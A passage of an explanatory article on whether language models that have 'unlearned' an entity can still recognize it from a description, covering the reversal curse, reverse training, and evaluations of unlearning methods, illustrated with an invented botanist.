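# Should a language model that has forgotten an entity still recognize it from a description?

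## What does it mean for a model to forget an entity?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove something a trained model learned, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to about 2016 and to the European Union's data protection regulation, whose Article 17 lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Lawyers still debate whether that article applies to trained models. Researchers have also proposed unlearning for copyrighted characters and dangerous knowledge. The target is often an entity, meaning a particular person, character, place, organization or event.

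A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The trained model computes anything it outputs about a person from those parameters.

### No record to delete

As Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can delete a person's details from a model the way a company can delete a row from a database, because no identifiable part of the parameters holds a given training example.

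Experiments on how models retrieve facts also suggest that blocking one path to a fact need not block the fact itself. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two open models of about eight billion parameters prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They tested which of the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation, have to process the name before the model can answer "German". They fed the other layers values from a run about a different person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers also worked.

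Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model's knowledge can also be fragmented by question format. They asked for the same fact in several formats, such as an open question, a blank to fill in and a multiple-choice question, and searched for small groups of components that the model needed for one fact in one format. In a representative test on the official languages of countries, switching off such a group cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. They warn that unlearning aimed at one format may leave the fact accessible in others. The facts were simple and the models fairly small, but the result shows that the statement "the model has forgotten this" is incomplete unless it specifies which questions no longer elicit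 the fact.

### The standard definitions

Mara Teld is an invented botanist who directs the Orvel garden and named an alpine moss after her sister. Suppose that a model learned these facts from the web and that Teld wants them removed from the model.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual framework. The training data D is split into a forget set F, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set R = D \ F, whose content it should keep. An unlearning algorithm starts from the model trained on D and should return a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on R alone. Developers of large models almost never have this retrained model, since it would cost roughly as much as the original, so Qiu and colleagues use a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the content of the forget set and should preserve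 everything else. The retrained model is still useful as a thought experiment, because it defines what a model could output about Teld if it had never been trained on the forget set. As will become clear, such a model could still output something about Teld.

The word "unlearning" now covers two aims, which Bogen and colleagues distinguish as removal, which takes information out of the model's parameters, and suppression, which keeps it out of the outputs. Suppression works either through further training that makes the unwanted answer less likely or through a filter that blocks the answer before it reaches the user. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression.

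A model can retain a fact even when it no longer answers questions about it correctly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) documents a case that arose without any unlearning algorithm, as researchers trained a model on one new fact after another. The model ended up answering every test question about some earlier facts incorrectly. When the training had consisted of repeated statements, such facts still kept about 69% of their original rise in log-probability, a measure of how likely the model is to produce the sentence stating the fact. Researchers dispute whether the goal should be to remove a fact or to suppress it, and the answer may depend on who requests the forgetting and what they ask for.

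### From a list of sentences to a person

In this framework the forget set is a list, but Teld has not asked anyone to delete a list. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish instance-level from entity-level unlearning. Instance-level unlearning deletes specific facts that somebody has written down in advance. Entity-level unlearning should delete everything the model knows about one entity, which they call the target set. Nobody can list the target set by inspecting the model's parameters, so the developer has to construct a forget set that stands in for it. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) states the goal more formally. Each entity e has a set of facts K(e), and the model should no longer recall, generate or depend on any of them, however a user phrases the question.

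Making a model forget half of what it knows about Teld may do little to remove the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confess What You Know* with 20 fictitious people. They taught a model ten question-answer pairs about each person and then requested the deletion of five. They used gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse so that the listed answers become less likely. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 on the requested facts. On the unrequested facts about the same people it fell to 0.624, hardly lower than the 0.658 for facts about people nobody had asked to forget. This suggests that most of the drop on the unrequested facts came from general damage to the model.

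Lengthening the list doesn't solve the problem either. When the request also covered facts the model had never learned, the figure for the other people dropped to 0.412. This result comes from one simple algorithm and invented biographies, but the practical difficulty is general. Teld can list facts about herself, but she can't see which ones the model memorized.

The model must also keep what it knows about other entities, such as Teld's sister, her colleagues and the garden. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of 20 well-known people to forget and 144 neighboring people to keep, where a neighbor is someone whose Wikipedia page and the target's link to each other. It has 15,651 questions about the people to forget and 90,954 about those to keep. The second group is only a sample of what must be kept, since the full retain set is everything else the model knows.

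*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways forgetting can fail. Under-forgetting leaves the target knowledge reachable through other questions, and over-forgetting damages knowledge the model should have kept. The paper also distinguishes direct, reverse and indirect questions, illustrated here with Teld. A direct question gives the name and asks for a fact, as in "Which garden does Mara Teld direct?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the entity, as in "Who directs the Orvel garden?" An indirect question asks for a fact about someone it identifies only by clues, as in "Which garden does the botanist who named an alpine moss after her sister direct?"

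### What a search for the name misses

The obvious way to build a forget set for Teld is to collect every text that contains "Mara Teld". Ma and colleagues do something similar. They prompt the model to write questions about the entity and keep only those that include its name. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) define the forget set as the training examples that contain the name. They acknowledge that this may omit texts with an implicit connection to the entity, but accept this because it makes the definition precise.

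Their criterion for success widens the gap. Where the name occurs, the unlearned model's internal activity should match the original model's activity for an unknown name, so "Who is Mara Teld?" should produce the same activity as a question about somebody who does not exist. Where the name does not occur, the activity should not change at all. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore process "Who directs the Orvel garden?" exactly as it did before and still answer "Mara Teld".

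People sometimes write about things without naming them. *IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) includes a passage in which a Japanese American speaker recalls a surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii and the forced relocation that followed. Most readers will recognize Pearl Harbor at once, though the passage never names it. A language model produced the passage by rewriting one that contained the name, so it shows that such text can identify its subject but is little evidence of how common such text is. *Implicit Entity Linking in Tweets* (Perera et al., 2017) labeled a sample of tweets containing the words "movie" or "film" and found that 21% of the references to specific movies left out the title. For books, it found about two unnamed references for every five named ones. These rates can't be assumed to hold for botanists, but there is no reason to expect a rate of zero.

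So a sentence like "The woman who runs the Orvel garden once named a moss after her sister" stays in the retain set, and a reference model retrained on data filtered by a name search would be trained on it. That model could fail the reverse question, because the name was not in its training data, and still pass the indirect one. It would nonetheless have forgotten Teld perfectly by the usual definition, because it is the standard of comparison.

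Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining experiment with passages instead of people in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected short passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages when the filter deleted only exact matches, and about 1% when it also caught partial overlaps. Many of the passages that the new models could still complete had near-duplicates in the data. Others, such as counting sequences, were predictable enough that a model could continue them without having seen them.

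### Four routes to Mara Teld

A model can therefore arrive at Teld in more than one way. Call the sister Ilse Teld, and compare these questions.

| Route | Sample question | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Stored link from description to name | Which botanist named an alpine moss after her sister? | A learned association that leads from the description to "Mara Teld" |
| Deduction from other stored facts | Who is the sister of the woman whose name the moss carries? | Two separate facts: the moss honors Ilse Teld, and Ilse's sister is Mara |
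| Description supplied in the prompt | A botanist directs the Orvel garden and named an alpine moss after her sister. Which of the garden's beds does she probably know best? | The prompt itself and ordinary reasoning |
| Derivation from general principles | If a botanist named a moss after her sister Ilse, what would the second word of its Latin name probably be? | The rules of botanical Latin, which suggest "ilseae" |

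When people say that a model recognizes somebody, they usually mean the stored link. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) explicitly require its removal in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*. A model that has forgotten Harry Potter should not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort. This requirement is separate from not answering "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied.

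Recognition comes in degrees even along this one route. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and identified cases in which a model failed to produce an object's name but still picked the right description for that name out of four. These cases show that a model can fail to produce a name and still have some connection to it. The names were common nouns, so the pattern may not hold for people.

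A model can deduce the link between Mara and the moss without any text that states it. But to answer with her name, it needs some surviving text that contains the name. Ilse has not asked to be forgotten, so her biography survives, and it probably mentions Mara by name. In the dataset of Choi and colleagues, every neighbor's page mentions the target at least once because of how they chose neighbors.

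When the prompt supplies the description, the model doesn't need to have stored anything about Teld, but what it adds to the description may still be unwelcome. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data. A user types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people.

A model can also reproduce a deleted fact from general principles, without a biography. In another example from Bogen and colleagues, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can produce a particular number that appeared only in the deleted data. The Latin name of Teld's moss is easier to produce, because the naming rules nearly determine it.

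"Recognize" can mean any of these four things, and a correct answer does not show which one happened. A model could answer the first question in the table from a stored link, or it could use Ilse as an intermediate step.

The definitions of forgetting disagree, so they don't settle which routes unlearning should close. A model retrained without any text that names Teld would lose the stored link but could still reason from a prompt or from botanical rules. The requirement in *Concept Unlearning* exempts facts already in the prompt but otherwise depends only on what the answer reveals, so deducing a name violates it just as much as looking one up. Teld might want all four routes closed, but a gardener who pastes her public biography into a prompt and asks for a summary has a fair claim to keep at least one open.

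## Why can a model know facts about a name but fail to find the name from the facts?

A model can lack a stored link from a description to Mara Teld's name even if nobody has tried to remove it. It may correctly answer "Which garden does Mara Teld direct?" but fail on "Who directs the Orvel garden?", although one sentence answers both. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A. This matters for unlearning because it looks like forgetting but occurs in models that have forgotten nothing.

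### What one training sentence changes

Next-word training moves through a text from left to right and, at each position, raises the probability of the word that actually comes next. On the sentence "Mara Teld directs the Orvel garden", it raises

P(Orvel garden | "Mara Teld directs the").

The reverse question depends on a different quantity:

P(Mara Teld | "The director of the Orvel garden is").

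In a single consistent probability distribution, Bayes' rule relates the probability of a name A given a description B to the probability of the description given the name: P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B). If P(A) and P(B) stayed fixed, raising P(B | A) would also raise P(A | B). But a language model computes these two conditional probabilities from different contexts. Nothing in its training ensures that they satisfy the rule, and in practice they don't. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, had pretrained models rank the same candidate names using sentences that went from name to description and sentences that went from description to name. The two rankings differed even after a correction for how likely each name was on its own.

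A toy model makes the asymmetry exact. Let W(y, x) be the score that the model gives to output y after input x, and turn scores into probabilities in the usual way:

P(y | x) = exp W(y, x) / Σ_z exp W(z, x).

One training step on "A is B" raises W(B, A) by an amount proportional to 1 − P(B | A). For every wrong answer C, it lowers W(C, A) by an amount proportional to P(C | A). All of these scores have A as input. The step does not change the scores with B as input, including W(A, B), which the model needs to answer the reverse question.

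*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the curse in simplified, single-layer models to this asymmetry of weights. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), summarizing the result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, write that the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never rises above a random guess. Real models have many layers and use the same parameters for many words, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, and the question has to be tested by experiment.

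### The 2023 experiments

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented people, so the models could not have learned about them from earlier text. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences (trained the finished model further on them), then asked it questions in new wording.

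When the question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. Names are easier to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.0% and 0.1%.

A model could have learned a reverse link from description to name that is too weak to beat other answers. Berglund and colleagues tested this by comparing the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. Adding more data, more paraphrases, or other facts shown in both orders as a hint that facts can be reversed didn't help either. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they fail because their parameters don't supply the name, not because they can't reason about the fact.

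The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the famous child of each of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. These figures understate the gap, because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training text, so they could only suspect that word order was the cause.

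### Recalling a name and recognizing it

More recent models do much better on reverse questions, at least about well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning that it could supply the missing entity when given the original passage up to that point, and then asked about the fact without the passage. The answer to a direct question is the entity that comes later in the passage, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first. For example, a passage about Oasis mentions that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse question.

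Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did better when asked directly. The gap is far smaller than the one for invented people, probably because the web states most well-known facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues had already suggested that this could mask the reversal curse.

When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. They compare the reversal curse to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

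When allowed to "think", which means writing out intermediate text before answering, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts that it had not encoded.

Thinking helps a model recall these facts even though they need no chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons, though they did not study reverse questions separately. The first is that thinking gives the model extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that the model writes down related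 facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. Giving the model a short list of such facts with thinking switched off recovered most of the benefit. However, when the model made up some of the intermediate facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

However, a model can pick a name from a list in a simpler way, by checking whether each name leads to the description. This doesn't require any link from the description to the name. Results from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suggest that models do something like this. They fine-tuned six open chat models on data about people invented by Berglund and colleagues, then asked for the name in two ways.

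| Order in the training sentences | Model names the person unaided | Model picks the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The first row matches Calderon and colleagues' finding that the models can't recall the name but can recognize it. In the second row, the models name the person almost perfectly without a list of options, but with one they fall to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Most of the facts the models wrote began with a name, even for people whose training sentences had put the description first. In one example, a model that had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and then chose Pendleton from the list. So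 the models seem to start from the names in the list, which works only if they learned to go from names to descriptions.

Seo and Lim used this to find a person's child with models that rarely name one when they complete "[parent]'s child is". For each candidate child c and parent p, they computed the average log-probability of the words of p after the prompt "[c]'s parent is", then picked the candidate with the highest score. On lists of 64 names, this found a true child for 87.9% of parents. The best score based on the requested direction, from parent to child, found one for 74.6%, using a correction tuned on known answers. The researchers also searched their whole inventory of names without ensuring that it included a true child. Their method then found one for 66.2% of parents, compared with 39.1% for scores based on the requested direction with a fixed, untuned correction.

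They also found that the better direction can switch. In their main data, the children were the well-known ones, and sentences starting with the child worked best. For 1,024 further facts in which only the parent had an English Wikipedia article, sentences starting with the parent worked better. Seo and Lim suggest that text about a notable person tends to make that person the subject. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two sets of facts also differed in era and in their names. If it is right, how a model stores Teld's post depends partly on whether she or the garden is more famous.

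### Word order and the missing direction

A model can learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations and still have trouble recalling a fact in reverse. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. They asked "Who is the son of A?" when the training text had stated only "A is the father of B". This question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their training order, with A first and B second. With suitable training, accuracy exceeded 95%. It was far lower when questions gave B and asked for A.

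The models did about as badly on reversed questions about symmetric relations such as friendship, where there is no inverse to understand. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). The experiment used small models and template sentences, but it separates the effect of word order from a failure to understand inverses, which is hard to do with web-trained models. The result clearly favors word order as the explanation.

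If word order is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on text in the other order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a backward copy of each training text, keeping the words in each name in their normal order. "Mara Teld directs the Orvel garden" would become "Orvel garden the directs Mara Teld", so the model learns to predict the name after the description. With this training, a seven-billion-parameter model named 90% of invented celebrities from their descriptions, up from 0%. A variant that reversed random segments of text reached 99%.

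A second experiment in the same work, with biographies of 100,000 invented people, is more relevant to recognition. After reverse training, models could give a person's full name 98–100% of the time from six biographical details, 79–95% of the time from three, and almost 0% of the time from the birth date alone. In the backward text, the name came after all the other details, so the models had apparently tied it to the combination rather than to each detail. Gains on real people were modest. Given a celebrity's parent, a smaller model that used reverse training from the start named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 10.4% of pairs, compared with 3.9% with standard training.

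Another remedy is masked training, in which the model learns to restore hidden words. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried it on facts that appeared in only one order, mixed with other facts that appeared in both. On the invented celebrities, a model that reads text in both directions reached 86.4% on reverse questions, and an ordinary left-to-right model with a masked copy of each sentence in its context reached 45.0%. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question would later ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The model must therefore practice predicting the name from the rest of the text, because seeing the text on both sides of a gap isn't enough.

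Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about how people are related. A model with one billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reverse questions, compared with almost none before. They also prove that the method works in a one-layer model if the model represents a relation and its inverse as exact opposites. Roughly, training that model finds the simplest weights that fit both the facts and the identity sentences, and those weights also include the reverse link.

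The effect may be fragile. When Seo and Lim used identity sentences with an eight-billion-parameter model and real parents and children, the model named the right child only 1.3% of the time. Masked training without any reverse answers did little better, at 1.8%. Coda-Forno and colleagues included many facts in both orders, which might explain their better results with masking, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

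### One association or two?

Calderon and colleagues interpret this as a recall failure, in which a model holds one association that runs both ways but sometimes can't get from the description to the name. Another interpretation is that the model stores "name to description" and "description to name" separately and may have learned only one.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether models trained with masking to answer in both directions store a fact and its reverse in a shared entry. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered in each direction and found that the two patterns were not especially close. They then trained a simple classifier to tell whether the difference between two patterns came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell these apart. This suggests that the model had learned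 the reverse as a second entry, rather than learning a general way to reverse facts. The test could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection might still exist.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, suffer much less from the reversal curse. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap in such a model. In the simplified version that Jeon and colleagues analyze, a visible word B adds α × Y(A, B) to the score of A at the hidden position. Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A, regardless of where the two words appear, and α is how much attention the model gives B from that position. Training on "___ directs the Orvel garden" therefore strengthens the same Y(A, B) that the model needs to complete "The director of the Orvel garden is ___".

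But the two sentences share a link from the garden to Teld. The link from Teld to the garden is a different number, Y(B, A). Such a model can reuse a link when the word order changes, but it still stores the two directions separately.

Multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for a single association than they seem, because a model can pass such a test using only the link from name to description. The second row of the table is also hard to explain with a single association. If the options only helped the model recall names, adding them should not have stopped it from producing a name it could already recall. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of a reverse link, even in the model's probabilities. So for facts that appeared in only one order in training, separate storage explains more of the evidence.

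It is much less clear whether this also explains GPT-5's results. GPT-5 has probably read many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders, so it may well have stored the link from description to name and only have trouble retrieving it. Testing the model with thinking doesn't settle the matter either, because Gekhman and colleagues observed that models often list candidate answers while they think, and a model that does so could check each candidate in the direction it knows, from name to facts. Finding out would require running the description-first experiment on a commercial model's training data, which nobody outside the company can do.

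### Two consequences for forgetting

If the directions are separate entries, erasing one may leave the other. Gradient ascent, the simple unlearning method from the previous section, reverses the sign of the training step. In the toy model, applying it to "Mara Teld directs the Orvel garden" lowers W(B, A) and leaves W(A, B) unchanged. If the original training text also included "The director of the Orvel garden is Mara Teld", the model can still produce her name from the description.

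Model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, has the same problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that an edit can succeed in the forward direction and leave reverse retrieval unchanged. Because a large model shares parameters between facts, unlearning in one direction may also weaken the other, and only tests on unlearned models can show how much. Still, if every question in the forget set contains Teld's name, the training does not directly target the model's ability to retrieve the name from a description.

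The second consequence is that a failed reverse question does not show that the link between Teld and the garden is gone. The name-first models of Lin and colleagues failed to name the person in more than 96% of cases, but still picked the right name from four options about two thirds to three quarters of the time. Someone with a list of the garden's staff could use Seo and Lim's method to score every name on it. Seo and Lim mention this risk and say it is why they used only relations already documented in Wikidata. The model might also produce the name after thinking, or from a fuller description, as in the biography experiment, where three details worked and a birth date did not.

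Obscure people need particular care because a model can encode facts about them and still fail to recall them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they studied. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Facts about a botanist like Teld could easily be in the model but hard to recall even before anyone asks for her removal.

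A multiple-choice test can't safely replace an open-ended one, since the description-first models failed multiple choice but could name people in open-ended answers. A tester therefore needs to use both formats and to ask the model the same questions before unlearning. If the model could name the director of the Orvel garden only 3% of the time before, the tester learns almost nothing about the unlearning from a score of 0% afterwards.

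## Do current unlearning methods stop a model recognizing an entity from a description?

Most current methods don't if the unlearning data always contains the entity's name. In several studies from 2026, unlearned models often responded to reverse and indirect questions with answers they no longer gave to direct questions. The gap between the two varies widely, and some of the most striking figures measure something other than recognition. Researchers had already run into the problem in 2023, when they tried to remove Harry Potter from a model.

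### Harry Potter in 2023

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. Their method took about one hour of processor time, compared with over 184,000 hours to train the model.

For each word in the books, they wanted to know what a model that had never read them would predict next. They estimated this in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for words that became more likely, since those words probably depend on the books. If v is a list of scores for every possible next word, their estimate was

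v_generic = v_original − α × max(0, v_copy − v_original),

with α set to 5. Second, they had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books, about 1,500 in all, with bland substitutes such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then recorded what the model predicted when the text contained the substitutes. They combined the two estimates and trained the model to make these generic predictions after the original text.

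"Who's Harry Potter?" tested a model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels on 300 prompts, some of which described Harry without naming him. One asked for a story about a mistreated boy who lives in a cupboard under the stairs and discovers that he has magical abilities. A score for how much the completions revealed about the novels fell from 0.290 before unlearning to 0.007 after. The new model also passed some tests that resemble reverse questions. When a prompt described a building in Diagon Alley that goblins run, the original model answered Gringotts, and the new one answered "the Academy of Magic". The forget set may explain this success, because about two thirds of it was the text of the novels, where a description often comes before a name. Training on it therefore probably also affected the model's ability to get from a description to a name.

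The new model still produced the names in response to other prompts. When Eldan and Russinovich asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts, though it placed the school in a "Harry Hex" series by another author. When they asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it gave the same word as the original model. Both prompts give a description and ask for a name. Eldan and Russinovich considered these leaks minor because they revealed only what a reader could find on Wikipedia, and they released the model so that others could look for more. Their overall score combines prompts that name the character with prompts that only describe him, so it doesn't measure how well the method worked on descriptions alone.

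### When the question leaves out the name

Peleg and colleagues built a test called SUITE that separates direct, reverse and indirect questions. It covers four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they wrote 25 facts and turned each into one question of each kind. For example, the direct question "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" becomes "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" in reverse. The indirect version asks for the number of seconds but identifies the event only as the disaster of January 1986.

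Each question also has ten paraphrased and five fill-in-the-blank variants. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of these versions elicits the answer. This rule is strict but appropriate, since a user who wants the answer can ask more than once.

Peleg and colleagues tested training on direct questions alone by using it to remove the *Challenger* disaster from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The training also included questions about related subjects that the model should keep. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still revealed.

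| Method | What the training does | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | Pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the input concerns the target | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| NPO | Treats the target answers as rejected answers and makes them less likely than in the original model | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| PDU | Suppresses the target answers as a constrained optimization problem | 12 | 24 | 92 |
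| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent on the target answers with ordinary training on the rest | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| JensUn | Trains the model to refuse target questions and to match its original outputs elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With RMU, the model revealed one of 25 facts when asked directly and all 25 when asked in reverse, probably because it had learned to react to the name, which reverse questions don't contain. It could no longer answer any questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, although it was supposed to keep that knowledge and the original model had answered 44% of them. It also failed on questions in which "Challenger" meant something else, including one about how to spell the word. Peleg and colleagues found that any capitalized "Challenger" triggered this failure and that a lowercase "challenger" did not.

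The results for NPO and PDU fit the previous section's account of separate directions. Training on direct questions made the facts less likely after the name, but the model could usually still name the entity from the facts. Indirect questions exposed far less than reverse ones. With NPO, they revealed only three facts beyond the four that direct questions had revealed.

GradDiff seems to work well against reverse questions, but it damaged the model. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%, and average accuracy on everything the model should have kept fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. JensUn left only three facts reachable in reverse and kept that average at 45.7%. JensUn++, the improved version that Peleg and colleagues propose, left one. So training on direct questions can sometimes stop a model from answering reverse questions too. A model trained to refuse may learn to refuse the whole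 topic. This would explain why, under both versions, the model could no longer answer any question about the shuttle itself, but nobody has tested the explanation.

These figures come from one well-known event and one small model, and each fact accounts for four percentage points. The 25 reverse questions also aren't independent tests, because they all have the same answer. A model that still associates any shuttle breakup with *Challenger* could get most of them right. It could also guess, since only two space shuttles were ever lost in flight and 15 rewordings give it several tries. A score of 100% therefore shows that the model can still produce the name easily, but not that 25 separate links survived.

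### How much would a retrained model get right?

SUITE has no retrained reference model, but Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) include one in *Erasing Without Remembering*, a study of 15 unlearning methods. In the part on recognition, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a set of factual questions from the ZsRE dataset, then applied 13 of the methods to a quarter of the questions. They trained the reference model only on the other three quarters.

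In an earlier version of *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) illustrate the test with the fact that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. A model that has forgotten this should also fail three related kinds of question. The scores in the table are the percentage of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's answer.

| Kind of question | Example | Questions to forget | Retrained reference | After unlearning, 13 methods |
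|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? | 96 | 50 | 82–97 |
| Another name for the person | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 73 | 50 | 65–97 |
| Chained | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | 259 | 49 | 82–99 |

Wang and colleagues' finding that the methods do reasonably well on reversed questions holds only in comparison with the other two kinds, which the methods struggle with. Even the best of the 13 methods scored more than 30 points above the reference model on reversed questions. The models also gave the correct answer a probability of between 55% and 86% after unlearning, compared with 17% for the reference model.

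The reference model had never been fine-tuned on these facts, yet it scored 50%, meaning it produced half of the correct wording. Perhaps it knew some of the facts from its original training or could guess part of an answer. Without this reference, a reader might take a score of 50% as a sign that the unlearning had half failed.

The lowest score for questions with another name, 65%, came from a method that leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt to answer as if it had never known about the subject. A model that follows this instruction can use its knowledge that the two names belong to the same person, whereas training on one name may not carry over to the other. The worst score on reversed questions, 97%, came from a simplified version of the Harry Potter method that leaves out the dictionary of substitutes. Eldan and Russinovich had already found that the rest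 of their method did little without the dictionary.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of each method so that the models stayed about equally useful on other questions. Harsher settings would presumably have removed more knowledge and done more damage to the models. The scores therefore show how much these methods remove with tolerable damage, not the most they could remove.

These results seem to contradict SUITE, where reverse questions revealed much more than indirect ones, but the two studies use different kinds of questions. An indirect question in SUITE identifies the event by clues and asks for the forgotten fact itself. A chained question gives the name and asks for a different fact, William's birthday, which the model may hold separately. The reversed questions also differ, because those in ZsRE have many different answers. Neither ranking of question types can be assumed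 to hold generally.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside models after unlearning with gradient ascent. At each layer, they ranked all possible next words by how strongly the model favored them. The first word of the correct answer rose sharply in the middle layers and stayed near the top in the final ones. This suggests that the model still retrieves the fact and that unlearning only makes the model somewhat less likely to output it.

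### Never naming someone and still recognizing them

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that avoids a name still recognizes the entity. They made a Llama model with eight billion parameters forget 11 musical acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and Queen. Then they prompted it without the acts' usual names, using nicknames, descriptions, quiz clues and sentences with a placeholder for the name. They compared their own unlearning method, ERUF, with four existing ones.

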